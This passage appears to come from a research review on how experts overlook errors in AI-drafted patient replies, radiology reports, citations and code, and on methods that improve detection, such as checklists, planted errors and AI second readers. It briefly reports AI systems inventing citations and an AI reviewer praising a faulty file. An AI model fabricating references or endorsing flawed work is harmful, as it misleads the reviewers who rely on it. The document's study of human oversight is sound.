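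The physicians probably missed the four errors for different reasons. Some may not have known that one draft's advice on COVID-19 vaccination was out of date. At least 13 of the 20 also missed a misspelt medicine name in another draft, although students in the proofreading experiments caught more than 80% of planted misspellings. The students knew that their job was to find errors, while the physicians were also trying to answer a patient. In the ketoacidosis case, the draft offered a common explanation that fits some of the symptoms, and the physicians may have accepted it for the same reason that chess players settle for a familiar checkmate.

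The researchers suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. This is possible, but four faulty drafts in 18 is a rate of 22%, much higher than in the experiments where rarity had its largest effects. Biro's team did not vary the rate, so they did not test this explanation. Afterwards, though, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% thought they were safe to use.

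Clinicians are much more selective in their daily work. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies. In three trials with real patients, clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts, and in one of these trials they used 2.6% with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 professionals at a large New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts.

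Low use means fewer faulty drafts reach patients, but it does not show that clinicians recognise the faulty ones. They may discard drafts mainly because the tone is wrong or the content is irrelevant. In that case, they would keep the drafts that read well, including any that are wrong. Such drafts exist. In one simulated study in the review, physicians judged that about 7% of GPT-4's replies to cancer patients could lead to severe harm or death.

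### Radiologists who edit AI reports

Experiments have found no loss of accuracy when radiologists start from an AI draft, though few have recorded which of the draft's errors the radiologists catch. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had three readers write reports on 20 chest CT scans. The readers started half of the reports from a simulated AI draft, and half of those drafts contained one to three planted errors. They started the other reports from the usual template, which describes everything as normal.

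The 30 final reports that began as AI drafts contained about 8 clinically significant errors in total, and the 29 that began as templates contained about 11. The difference was not statistically significant. Readers took a median of 435 seconds with the AI drafts and 573 with the templates. Acosta and colleagues do not report how many planted errors remained in the final reports. The template is also an odd baseline, because it is wrong wherever the patient has an abnormality. Every reader knows this, so nobody would mistake it for a finished report. Several of the researchers work for a company that develops radiology AI.

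A much larger study, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), followed radiologists at a 12-hospital health system. It compared 11,980 X-ray reports written with AI drafts to the same number written without them. The reports written with AI drafts took 15.5% less time. Other radiologists then reviewed 800 of the cases without knowing which reports had begun as AI drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy.

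The equal accuracy is reassuring about the final reports. The radiologists edited the drafts heavily, changing the equivalent of 31% of the words in a typical chest report and 63% in a typical report on another part of the body. But equal accuracy could hide missed errors, because a draft may remind a radiologist of one finding and mislead them about another. In the British mammography trial, similar gains and losses cancelled out. The AI reports also came after the others, and the researchers did not assign them at random.

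Radiologists may also accept AI reports more readily as they gain experience with them. In a study of 756 chest X-rays, five radiologists approved a growing share of AI reports without changes, which the researchers take as a sign of growing confidence (Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*). The radiologists could have learned when the AI was right, or they could have stopped looking for its mistakes. Counting the errors in the approved reports would help show which explanation is correct.

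AI reports no longer contain many more errors than human ones, at least for chest X-rays. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found critical errors in 4.6% of AI reports and 3.0% of reports by other radiologists. In another large comparison, included in the review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, 18.5% of AI reports and 17.8% of radiologists' reports missed something, while 11.3% and 9.7%, respectively, mentioned something that wasn't there.

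These comparisons are accurate only if the raters were equally good at finding errors in both kinds of report. If AI errors are harder to spot, the raters will have missed more of them, and the true gap is larger than the measured one.

### A second opinion on AI and human readings

One experiment compares how well experts correct real AI errors and real human errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. On each mammogram, a first reader had already drawn boxes around anything suspicious. The researchers randomized whether that first reader was an AI system or one of five other radiologists, and whether the second reader was told which it was. The boxes looked the same in either case, so differences in presentation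 can't explain the results.

The second reader could accept a box, dismiss it or add another. Across both kinds of first reader, the results for individual breasts were:

| First reader's decision | Number | Second reader got it right | Second reader got it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 | 32 |
| Marked a breast without cancer | 394 | 193 | 201 |
| Marked a cancer | 316 | 303 | 13 |
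| Correctly left a breast unmarked | 998 | 943 | 55 |

The second readers missed 62% of the cancers that the first reader had missed. Some of these cancers may have been practically invisible, but this is further evidence that experts often fail to correct other experts.

Sossavi and colleagues found that second readers were more likely to correct a wrong first reading if it came from the AI. After allowing for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first. This seems to contradict the idea that AI errors are harder to catch.

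However, most of the advantage came from rejecting the AI's false alarms. The AI produced more of these than the radiologists did, and some were easy to dismiss. Second readers rejected 63% of the boxes the AI drew around large harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those around harmless masses. The AI and the human readers made different kinds of mistakes, so the result does not show that a radiologist would treat the same mistake differently depending on its source.

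The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly, roughly one in twelve of those it had found, but none that a human first reader had marked. They caught 85.2% of cancers when the AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did. The dismissed cancers are enough to account for the gap. The researchers had given the second readers a summary of the AI's performance and common failures, and the readers seem to have discounted its marks whether those were right or wrong.

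Knowing whether the first reader was an AI or a colleague appeared to help second readers, who corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew and in 13.6% when they did not. According to the study's summary, the difference came from knowing that the first reader was an AI, but the published comparison also includes cases in which second readers knew it was a colleague. Showing the effect of the AI label would require separate figures for AI and colleague cases. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI system.

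### Invented citations

Peer reviewers also let through references that do not exist. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI writing, checked 4,841 papers that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025. It found 100 fabricated citations in 53 of them, although three to five experts had reviewed each paper (*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026)).

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 such references in 14 papers on computing education. At one conference, the number rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in the 2026 proceedings. One reference gave the title and venue of a real paper but listed the wrong authors, who had not written any paper together that year. They were all prominent in the field, so their names fit the topic, much as Moses's name seems to fit in a question about the ark.

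These cases show that such errors get past experts, but not how often. The searches covered only published papers, so they could not count the fabricated citations that reviewers caught. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) compares submissions with accepted papers in computational linguistics. Papers with suspected fabrications were less common among those accepted, so peer review seems to filter some out. But reviewers may have rejected those papers for other reasons, since authors who don't check their references may be careless elsewhere too.

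Expectation also probably didn't cause most of these misses. Reviewers seldom look up every reference, and many probably never read the reference list closely. Incidents in court are hard to interpret for the same reason. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The case shows that lawyers can fail to check citations, but not whether they miss more errors in AI briefs than in those written by a junior colleague. To find out, researchers could plant equally wrong citations in both kinds of brief and count how many lawyers question them.

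### Code that AI wrote

Most experiments on code review have changed only the label on the code. The evidence about real AI code is less direct. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues describe, 47 people did programming tasks that involved security. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one but were more confident that it was secure. They checked the AI's suggestions as they worked, so they presumably accepted some that had flaws. But the experiment does not distinguish flaws the AI introduced from those the programmers would have made anyway.

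Developers say they check AI code differently from human code. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 55% said that working through the critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 29% for a human-written one. They also put less weight on automated test coverage when the code was AI-written. This approach could help them catch logical errors that tests miss. A developer in Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking study thought AI code could pass such checks and "still be logically wrong".

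However, Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that many changes by AI agents get no human review, so a reviewer's expectations can't explain why errors in those changes were missed.

People and AI systems also make different errors in code. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, found that AI code was generally simpler and more repetitive, but had more serious security flaws and more leftovers, such as unused code. Human code was harder to maintain. Developers in Singh and colleagues' experiment accepted more wrong revisions when code was complex, so simpler AI code might be easier to check. But a security flaw may be hard to see in code that otherwise works.

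### Whether AI errors are harder to spot

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues that errors are harder to catch in AI-generated code than in human code. People make mistakes for many reasons, such as forgetting something or misunderstanding a requirement, and a reviewer who thinks differently from the author can often see the fault. A language model builds its output from probable continuations, so even its faulty code looks right.

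Spinellis also argues that AI removes a safeguard. Without AI, programmers have to understand unfamiliar code before they can change it successfully. Reviewing an AI-written change that has passed the automated tests doesn't check their understanding in this way, and people often overestimate how well they understand how things work.

The argument about plausible output fits the research on the Moses illusion, because a system that favours probable words might well produce many close substitutes for the right ones. But several things weaken the argument:

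- Human errors can be plausible too. Medical journal reviewers missed most of the errors that other people had planted in manuscripts.
- AI errors can be bizarre, like the feathered lion in Tang and colleagues' study.
- Automated tests remove the errors that make a program fail visibly, whoever wrote it. The errors that reach a reviewer are therefore harder to spot in human code as well.
- Reviewers may give people the benefit of the doubt. A game developer in Khojah and colleagues' study assumed that strangely complex code from a person had a reason behind it, but said that the same code from an AI would stand out immediately.

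Reviewers of human code have always had to judge changes they didn't write, but they could usually assume that the author understood the change. The lack of that safeguard in AI code may do more to increase the number of errors that reach reviewers than to make each error harder to see.

Neither Spinellis nor other writers give detection rates. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, confident AI text increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. The closest is a study of ten radiology readers, reported in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. Readers were more likely to accept correct AI advice when it came with a better explanation, but the researchers warn that good explanations may also lead readers to rely on wrong advice. They suggest that expertise may protect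 against this. The study compared AI explanations with each other, not with human ones.

*Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) measured plausibility in a different sense. Annotators rated faulty programs by students and by an AI that imitated them, counting a program as plausible if its faults seemed to result from a single recognisable misconception. They took 84% of the AI's programs for students' work and gave them a higher average plausibility score than the students' programs, 4.27 compared with 3.78. But an error can look typical without looking correct, and a textbook mistake may be easier for a reviewer to find than the muddle in a real student's program.

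### What each study varied

The table shows which of the four differences between AI and human drafts changed in the main experiments. "Varied" means the researchers changed that difference deliberately, and "mixed" means it changed along with other things. A dash means it stayed the same or the researchers did not study it.

| Study | Work under review | Polish | Source label | Kind of error | Error rate |
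|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | Journal manuscript | – | Varied (authors' names) | – | – |
| Schroter and colleagues | Journal manuscripts | – | – | – | – |
| Biro and colleagues | AI replies to patients | – | – | – | – |
| Acosta and colleagues | AI drafts or blank templates | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Varied within AI drafts |
| Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues | X-ray reports with or without AI drafts | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
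| Sossavi and colleagues | AI or human mammogram readings | – | Varied | Mixed | Mixed |
| Atlassian | Business proposal | Varied | – | – | – |
| Yamada | Machine translations | Mixed | – | Mixed | Mixed |
| Goulas and colleagues | Marks for schoolwork | – | Varied | Varied (harsh or lenient) | – |
| Singh and colleagues | Code revisions | – | Varied | – | – |
| Evans and colleagues | Mammograms | – | – | – | Varied, along with the setting |

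None of these studies varied polish, source label and error rate independently. Sossavi and colleagues compared AI and human errors most directly, but their second readers reviewed boxes on images, which have no wording to polish. Atlassian's experiment on polish and the Greek experiment on labels each did better at isolating one factor, but neither used errors from real AI work.

### The missing experiment

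A fair test would give the same experts documents from their own field and vary one thing at a time. Researchers would first collect real errors from AI drafts and human drafts, and have other experts confirm that each is wrong and that a competent reviewer could recognise it. They would then plant errors from both sources in the same documents. Automated methods could help. Xi and colleagues used AI models to insert errors that undermine a main claim into hundreds of published papers, and filtered out trivial changes. They did this to test AI models, but human reviewers could check the same papers. Such a collection would include only errors that AI models chose, so researchers would still have to add human ones.

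Each document would have a rough and a polished version with the same length, facts and errors. Half the copies of each version would name a colleague as the author and half would name an AI system. Nobody would see the same document twice.

The error rate is harder to vary, because reviewers need time to learn what to expect. One group could first review a series of mostly clean documents, and another a series full of errors. Both would then review the same test documents, and the researchers would compare how many errors each group caught. Putting fewer errors in one group's test documents instead would leave too few to measure how often that group catches them.

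The researchers could analyse the results with a model like this, where p is the chance that a reviewer catches a particular error:

log[p / (1 − p)] = baseline + polish + label + error rate + kind of error + reviewer + document

Each term is how much that factor raises or lowers the log odds of catching the error. The reviewer and document terms account for some people being better at finding errors and some documents being harder to check. Reviewers would also have to judge passages without errors, so that the researchers could tell whether a change had affected the reviewers' sensitivity or only their criterion.

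Such an experiment would have to be much larger than Biro's, in which 20 physicians had 80 chances between them to catch an error. Suppose that experts catch 33% of errors in rough drafts and 25% in polished ones. To have an 80% probability of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to give experts about 500 chances to catch an error in each version, or 1,000 in total. For example, 125 experts could each review documents containing a total of eight errors.

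The same 1,000 chances to catch an error could also test the effect of the label, because half of the rough documents and half of the polished ones would be labeled as AI output and the rest as a colleague's work. The study would need somewhat more than 1,000, because reviewers differ in how careful they are, so the results from any one reviewer tend to be alike. Testing whether polish has a different effect under an AI label than under a colleague's name would take about four times as many chances, if the two effects also differed by 8 points.

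A separate group of experts should review unaltered AI and human drafts in which other specialists have already found as many errors as they can. In real work, these drafts differ in polish, label, kind of error and error rate all at once, and the effects of those differences may add up or cancel out. The group's reviews would show how many errors get through from each source, and the controlled experiment could then help explain the difference.

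## What reduces these misses

Researchers have tested several ways to help people catch more errors, mostly in proofreading and medical imaging rather than on AI drafts. Each method usually helps with only one stage at which a reviewer can miss an error. For example, reading aloud may help a reviewer notice a wrong word, but it won't prompt them to look for what the draft has left out. Some methods mainly make reviewers more willing to flag something as an error, which also produces more false alarms.

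### Reading aloud and changing the font

Reading aloud is probably the best-supported simple way to catch more errors when proofreading. *When Revising, Read Out Loud* (Nebel, 2022) describes an experiment in which Cushing and Bodner had people proofread passages silently, aloud, or in Sans Forgetica, a font designed to be hard to read. Each passage contained one to five errors of grammar or word choice that a standard spelling and grammar check is less likely to find. People did far better reading aloud than in either other condition. But they rated reading aloud and reading silently as equally effective both before and after the task, so reviewers' own impressions are a poor guide to which method works.

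Reading aloud probably helps because the reader has to produce every word, though people often still say a doubled "the" only once. It is also unreliable for catching false statements, since people who read aloud questions like the one about Moses still missed many of the errors.

The main drawback of reading aloud is that it is often slower. It also may not help reviewers find flaws in an argument. *Reading text aloud benefits memory but not comprehension* (Roberts, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments in which reading aloud consistently improved people's memory of a text but not their understanding of it. *Thinking one thing, saying another* (Franklin, Mooneyham and colleagues, 2013) found that people's minds wandered more when they read aloud than when they read silently. Their intonation stayed nearly normal while their minds wandered, so a reviewer can sound attentive when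 they aren't.

There is little evidence that changing the font helps, since Cushing and Bodner's hard-to-read font did not improve proofreading. Mouthaan and Vitello (2022) reviewed research on layout in *What impacts success in proofreading?* and found more consistent evidence for wider line spacing and for larger type, up to a point. They also suggest covering all but a small part of the text, but say their recommendations still need testing.

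Another common piece of advice is to read the text backwards. *Why?*, a guide for writers, recommends reading aloud from the last sentence to the first, so that the overall message doesn't lead the reader to correct mistakes silently. The guide says this is far slower than ordinary reading aloud. There seems to be no good test of whether the method works. It leaves each sentence intact, so readers can still predict a word from the rest of its sentence. It also makes contradictions between paragraphs harder to notice.

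### Checklists and questions about what is missing

Checklists can direct reviewers to things they would otherwise not examine. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) tested one on radiotherapy plans generated by software. Eight physicists each reviewed ten plans, five of which contained a planted error, and caught 27 of the 40 errors (68%). Two weeks later they reviewed ten similar plans with a 90-item checklist and caught 35 of 40 (88%).

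Everyone used the checklist second, so practice may explain part of the gain. The physicists found the list too long, so the researchers cut it to 18 items. They then randomly assigned 14 trainees to review plans with or without it. Trainees with the list caught 70% of the errors and those without it caught 53%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference may also be smaller, because an average given elsewhere in the paper works out to 58% for the trainees without the list.

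Participants said that the checklists did not make their reviews longer. The researchers do not report how often people objected to sound plans, so the checklists' effect on false alarms is unknown. They also took the planted errors from the risk analysis they used to write the checklist. The result is therefore evidence that a checklist helps people catch the errors its writers foresaw. For instance, the physicists caught 25% of the errors in scaling the dose without the checklist and 75% with it.

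General checklists have done worse with experienced readers. In *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 2006), 20 readers used a checklist to examine 57 chest X-rays. The readers did not show satisfaction of search (the "SOS" in the title), but their overall accuracy was only 0.68, compared with 0.75 for readers in an earlier experiment who had described their search aloud. Accuracy here is the chance that a reader rates an abnormal image as more suspicious than a normal one, so guessing would score 0.50. The researchers concluded that their results did not justify recommending a checklist.

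The readers had to look away from the image to use that checklist, which may have disrupted their search. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016) therefore tested a spoken checklist with 20 radiologists in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*. The radiologists still became much more reluctant to report anything else when the researchers added a nodule to an image. This is a shift in criterion, which a list of places to look may do little to change.

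Novices may gain more from checklists. In *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, Kok, Abed and Robben (2017) had 40 students examine 18 chest X-rays. On images with several abnormalities, students with a checklist detected 50.1% of the abnormalities, more than students without one.

Asking reviewers what is missing should help them notice omissions, because nothing on the page points to them. But no one seems to have tested this with experts who review documents. The question may also need to be specific. Radiologists who had to say whether they had checked their blind spots missed the breast mass about as often as those who weren't asked, while nearly all of those whose checklist named a breast mass found it. A checklist for a business proposal might therefore ask "How will people learn to use this?" and "What result would count as failure?" instead of "Is anything missing?"

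### Judging before seeing the answer

Reviewers could avoid fixating on a draft's solution by working out their own answer before they read the draft. They could also record their judgement before they see an AI system's verdict. Both suggestions are sensible and more specific than a warning like Luchins's "Don't be blind", but neither has had a good direct test in document review.

The closest evidence comes from breast screening. In *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*, Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013) had nine radiologists and three trainees read 200 examinations twice. In one session, the readers recorded their findings and then saw all of the software's marks. In the other, the marks stayed hidden unless a reader clicked on an area. The software then showed whether it had marked that area and its rating of how suspicious the area was.

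| Way of reading | Accuracy | Cancers detected |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing any marks | 0.57 | – |
| After seeing all marks | no change | 67 of 80 (84%) |
| With marks on request | 0.62 | 73 of 80 (91%) |

The cancer counts come from AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*. The accuracy measure covers only the low false-alarm rates typical of screening, so its improvement means that readers became better at telling cancers from harmless areas, not just more willing to report cancers.

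Readers also recorded their findings before seeing the ordinary marks, so judging first was evidently not enough to make those marks useful. It might still have protected readers from being misled, but the average can't show whether it did, because gains on some cancers could have cancelled out losses on others.

The benefit of marks on request also has more than one possible explanation. Readers asked about only a few areas, so they saw fewer false marks. But the marks on request also came with a suspicion score, which the ordinary marks lacked, and the score alone may have helped. In Health Imaging's *Asking for help*, Hupse and colleagues suggest this method might find cancers earlier without more false-positive recalls. However, it can't help with a cancer in an area the reader doesn't ask about.

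For documents, the equivalent would be to hide an AI checker's comments until the reviewer has finished a first pass, or to let the reviewer ask the checker about particular passages. Either would reduce the risk that a lack of comments reassures the reviewer, but would use up some of the time the checker was meant to save. A quicker option, though untested, is for the reviewer to take a few minutes before opening the draft to list what a good answer must include. The list would give the reviewer specific questions about what is missing.

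### Planting errors and giving feedback

Airports try to keep screeners alert by sometimes inserting artificial images of threats, such as weapons, into X-ray images of real bags. Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, explain that the machine displays a message when the screener finds the artificial threat, misses it, or raises an alarm when there was none.

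Inserting known targets makes targets seem more common, so people become more willing to report one (a looser criterion). *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of which contained a target. Among these, the researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 bags in which half had a target, and gave feedback only in those blocks. People no longer missed more targets in the 2% bags than in the blocks. They also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (d') was about the same. Later studies of airport screeners and of laboratory staff who check for cervical cancer, however, found better sensitivity, but the effect of such a block fades within a few dozen images.

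Chen and Howe tested whether known targets could replace a second reader. In the standard arrangement, two people searched each display for a faint letter T, and a third settled their disagreements. In the alternative, one person searched each display, and the time saved went to searching extra displays that always contained a T. These raised the share of displays with a T from 4% to 44%. The participants knew about the extra displays and received feedback on them.

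With the extra targets, people found more of the real ones but also appeared to raise more false alarms. The statistical analysis gave odds of 11 to 1 that their criterion had loosened, but only 3 to 1 that their sensitivity had improved. They also took longer to decide that a display had no target, 22.8 seconds instead of 13.5. In a second experiment, with blurred discs that resembled tumours, hits and false alarms again rose while sensitivity stayed about the same. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial. Both experiments were small, with 14 people doing the initial searches in each.

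Planted errors probably also have to resemble the real ones. In another of Wolfe and colleagues' experiments, people found more of the rare tools when another kind of tool was common. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of displays did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. If the same is true of documents, planting typos will not help a reviewer notice invented quotations. An editor would have to plant false quotations instead, and remove every one before publication.

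When errors are rare, telling reviewers the result of every decision can make misses more likely, because they mostly learn that they were right to report nothing. Feedback about misses has the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Schwark and colleagues in which people who were falsely told that they had missed targets then found more of the real ones. But in a simulated mammography task by Kunar and colleagues, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer. An editor who plants errors can give honest feedback about misses, because the editor knows which planted errors the reviewer missed. Atlassian's "Early Draft" label and request for feedback took almost no time and may also have made people more willing to report errors, though the effect on false alarms is unknown.

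### A second reviewer

A second reviewer catches some of what the first one misses, but usually less than simple arithmetic suggests. Suppose that each of two reviewers misses 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, they jointly miss:

0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, or 9%

Independence means that an error the first reviewer missed is no harder than average for the second. That is rarely true, because some errors are harder for everyone. For two equally good reviewers who work separately, the general rule is:

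share both miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across errors

The variance measures how much the errors differ in difficulty. Here are three cases in which each reviewer misses 30% overall:

| Errors in the draft | Variance | Share both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every error has a 30% chance of being missed | 0 | 9% |
| Half have a 10% chance and half have a 50% chance | 0.04 | 13% |
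| 30% are always missed and the rest never | 0.21 | 30% |

Shared expectations increase the variance. If a sentence leads both reviewers to expect "from", both are more likely to overlook "form". A name that fits the topic will seem right to both. If both know the author is usually reliable, both may look less carefully. This can happen even if they never discuss the draft. If the second reviewer also sees the first has approved it, their misses will probably overlap even more.

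The evidence fits this reasoning. According to Chen and Howe, Wolfe and colleagues found that two people searching for rare targets missed no fewer of them than the better searcher did alone. In the mammogram experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers missed 62% of the cancers the first reader had missed but only 4% of those the first reader had marked. The second readers could see the first reader's marks, so the difficulty of the cancers and the influence of the marks may both have contributed to this difference.

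Different kinds of checks seem to work better together. Nealon and colleagues cite a study by Ford and colleagues in which a physicist's review caught 63% of errors in radiotherapy, while all the checks together caught 97%. The other checks included reviews by physicians and therapists and a measurement of the radiation beam, which doesn't depend on what anyone expects to read in the plan. For a report, one reviewer could check the argument while another compares each figure with its source without reading the argument.

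A second reviewer takes up another person's time and adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly queries 10% of sound passages, and these false alarms are independent, together they will query 19%. A third person can settle disagreements, as in breast screening in Victoria, Australia, but won't catch an error that both reviewers missed.

### AI as a second reader

An AI system can be a cheap second reader. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had 11 AI systems review them. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors for about 30 cents per paper, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Litvak tested them between March and June 2026, so newer models may well do better.

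Combining different systems helped a lot, but their misses were not independent. If they had been, the share of errors missed by all 11 systems would be the product of their miss rates, about 0.00015, or practically none of the 100 errors. In fact, all 11 missed the same seven errors. All seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. In one paper, for example, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged that some measures might be unreported.

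Litvak did not count false positives. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and it is unclear how many of the comments that didn't match a planted error were correct. Someone would have to read about 51 comments per paper to find out. Litvak also made the test harder after AI models found the original errors too easily, and used no human reviewers. The 71% therefore can't be compared with the roughly one-third of errors that medical journal reviewers caught in older experiments.

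*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of the same 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Forty-five scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from those reviews. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues no human reviewer had mentioned. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer of each paper, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported.

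Two AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their points, compared with 3% for two humans. An AI reviewer may therefore add more to a human review than to another AI review. But the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, which may have led them to choose the same prominent issues. Human reviewers also choose what to mention, so their low overlap doesn't prove that they miss different errors.

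Omissions were also a weakness of AI reviewers in a study of agent instruction files, which tell AI coding tools how to behave in a software project. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, classified the comments that people and AI reviewers had made on changes to these files:

| Concern | Share of human comments | Share of AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Missing content | 24.6% | 5.4% |
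| Wrong facts | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Rules that should not exist | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Conflicts with other rules or files | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Spelling, formatting or layout | 2.8% | 19.0% |

These figures cover only the concerns reviewers chose to raise, so they don't measure what reviewers were able to find. Yang and colleagues therefore gave three AI tools the full project and checked whether they raised the same concerns as the human reviewers. The tools recovered only 1.3–3.9% of 1,912 concerns. Of the 648 concerns about missing content, the best tool recovered 27.

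This is a demanding standard, because many of the concerns depended on knowing what the project's developers wanted. The comparison also does not count valid problems that the AI tools found and the humans overlooked. But the tools sometimes endorsed a fault. One AI reviewer praised a file for its correct folder structure, although the file referred to a folder that did not exist. Someone who read that comment first might be less likely to check the folder.

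These results suggest using AI to look for inconsistencies and mistakes in a draft, and asking people to concentrate on what is missing from it. Reviewers should probably read the AI's comments after their own first pass, since developers who started from an AI review tended to concentrate on the code it had commented on. If an AI system also wrote the draft, a different system may check it better, though it could still miss some of the same errors.

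### Tests and proof checkers

Some checks involve no expectations. A spreadsheet can recalculate a total, and a program can confirm that every reference in a report appears in the bibliography. Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct answers. As Yang and colleagues point out, such tools can reject faulty code before anyone reviews it, but no comparable tool can establish whether an instruction in ordinary prose is true, necessary or up to date.

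Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include, whereas a mathematical proof about software can cover every possible input. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It checks the last step as strictly as the first, however rare errors are and whoever wrote the proof.

But a person still has to judge whether the proof is about the right thing. Suppose that a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists of numbers, and writes this requirement:

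For every input list, the numbers in the output list are in increasing order.

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this requirement, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The proof checker would correctly accept a proof that the program satisfies it. The requirement should also include a condition that the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input.

A reviewer who knows what sorting means could easily miss this, because they may supply the missing condition without noticing, as a proofreader supplies a missing "the". The accepted proof could also reassure them. Reviewers can look for such gaps by asking whether a useless program could still meet the requirement. This takes some effort, but the requirement is often much shorter to read than the program or the proof.
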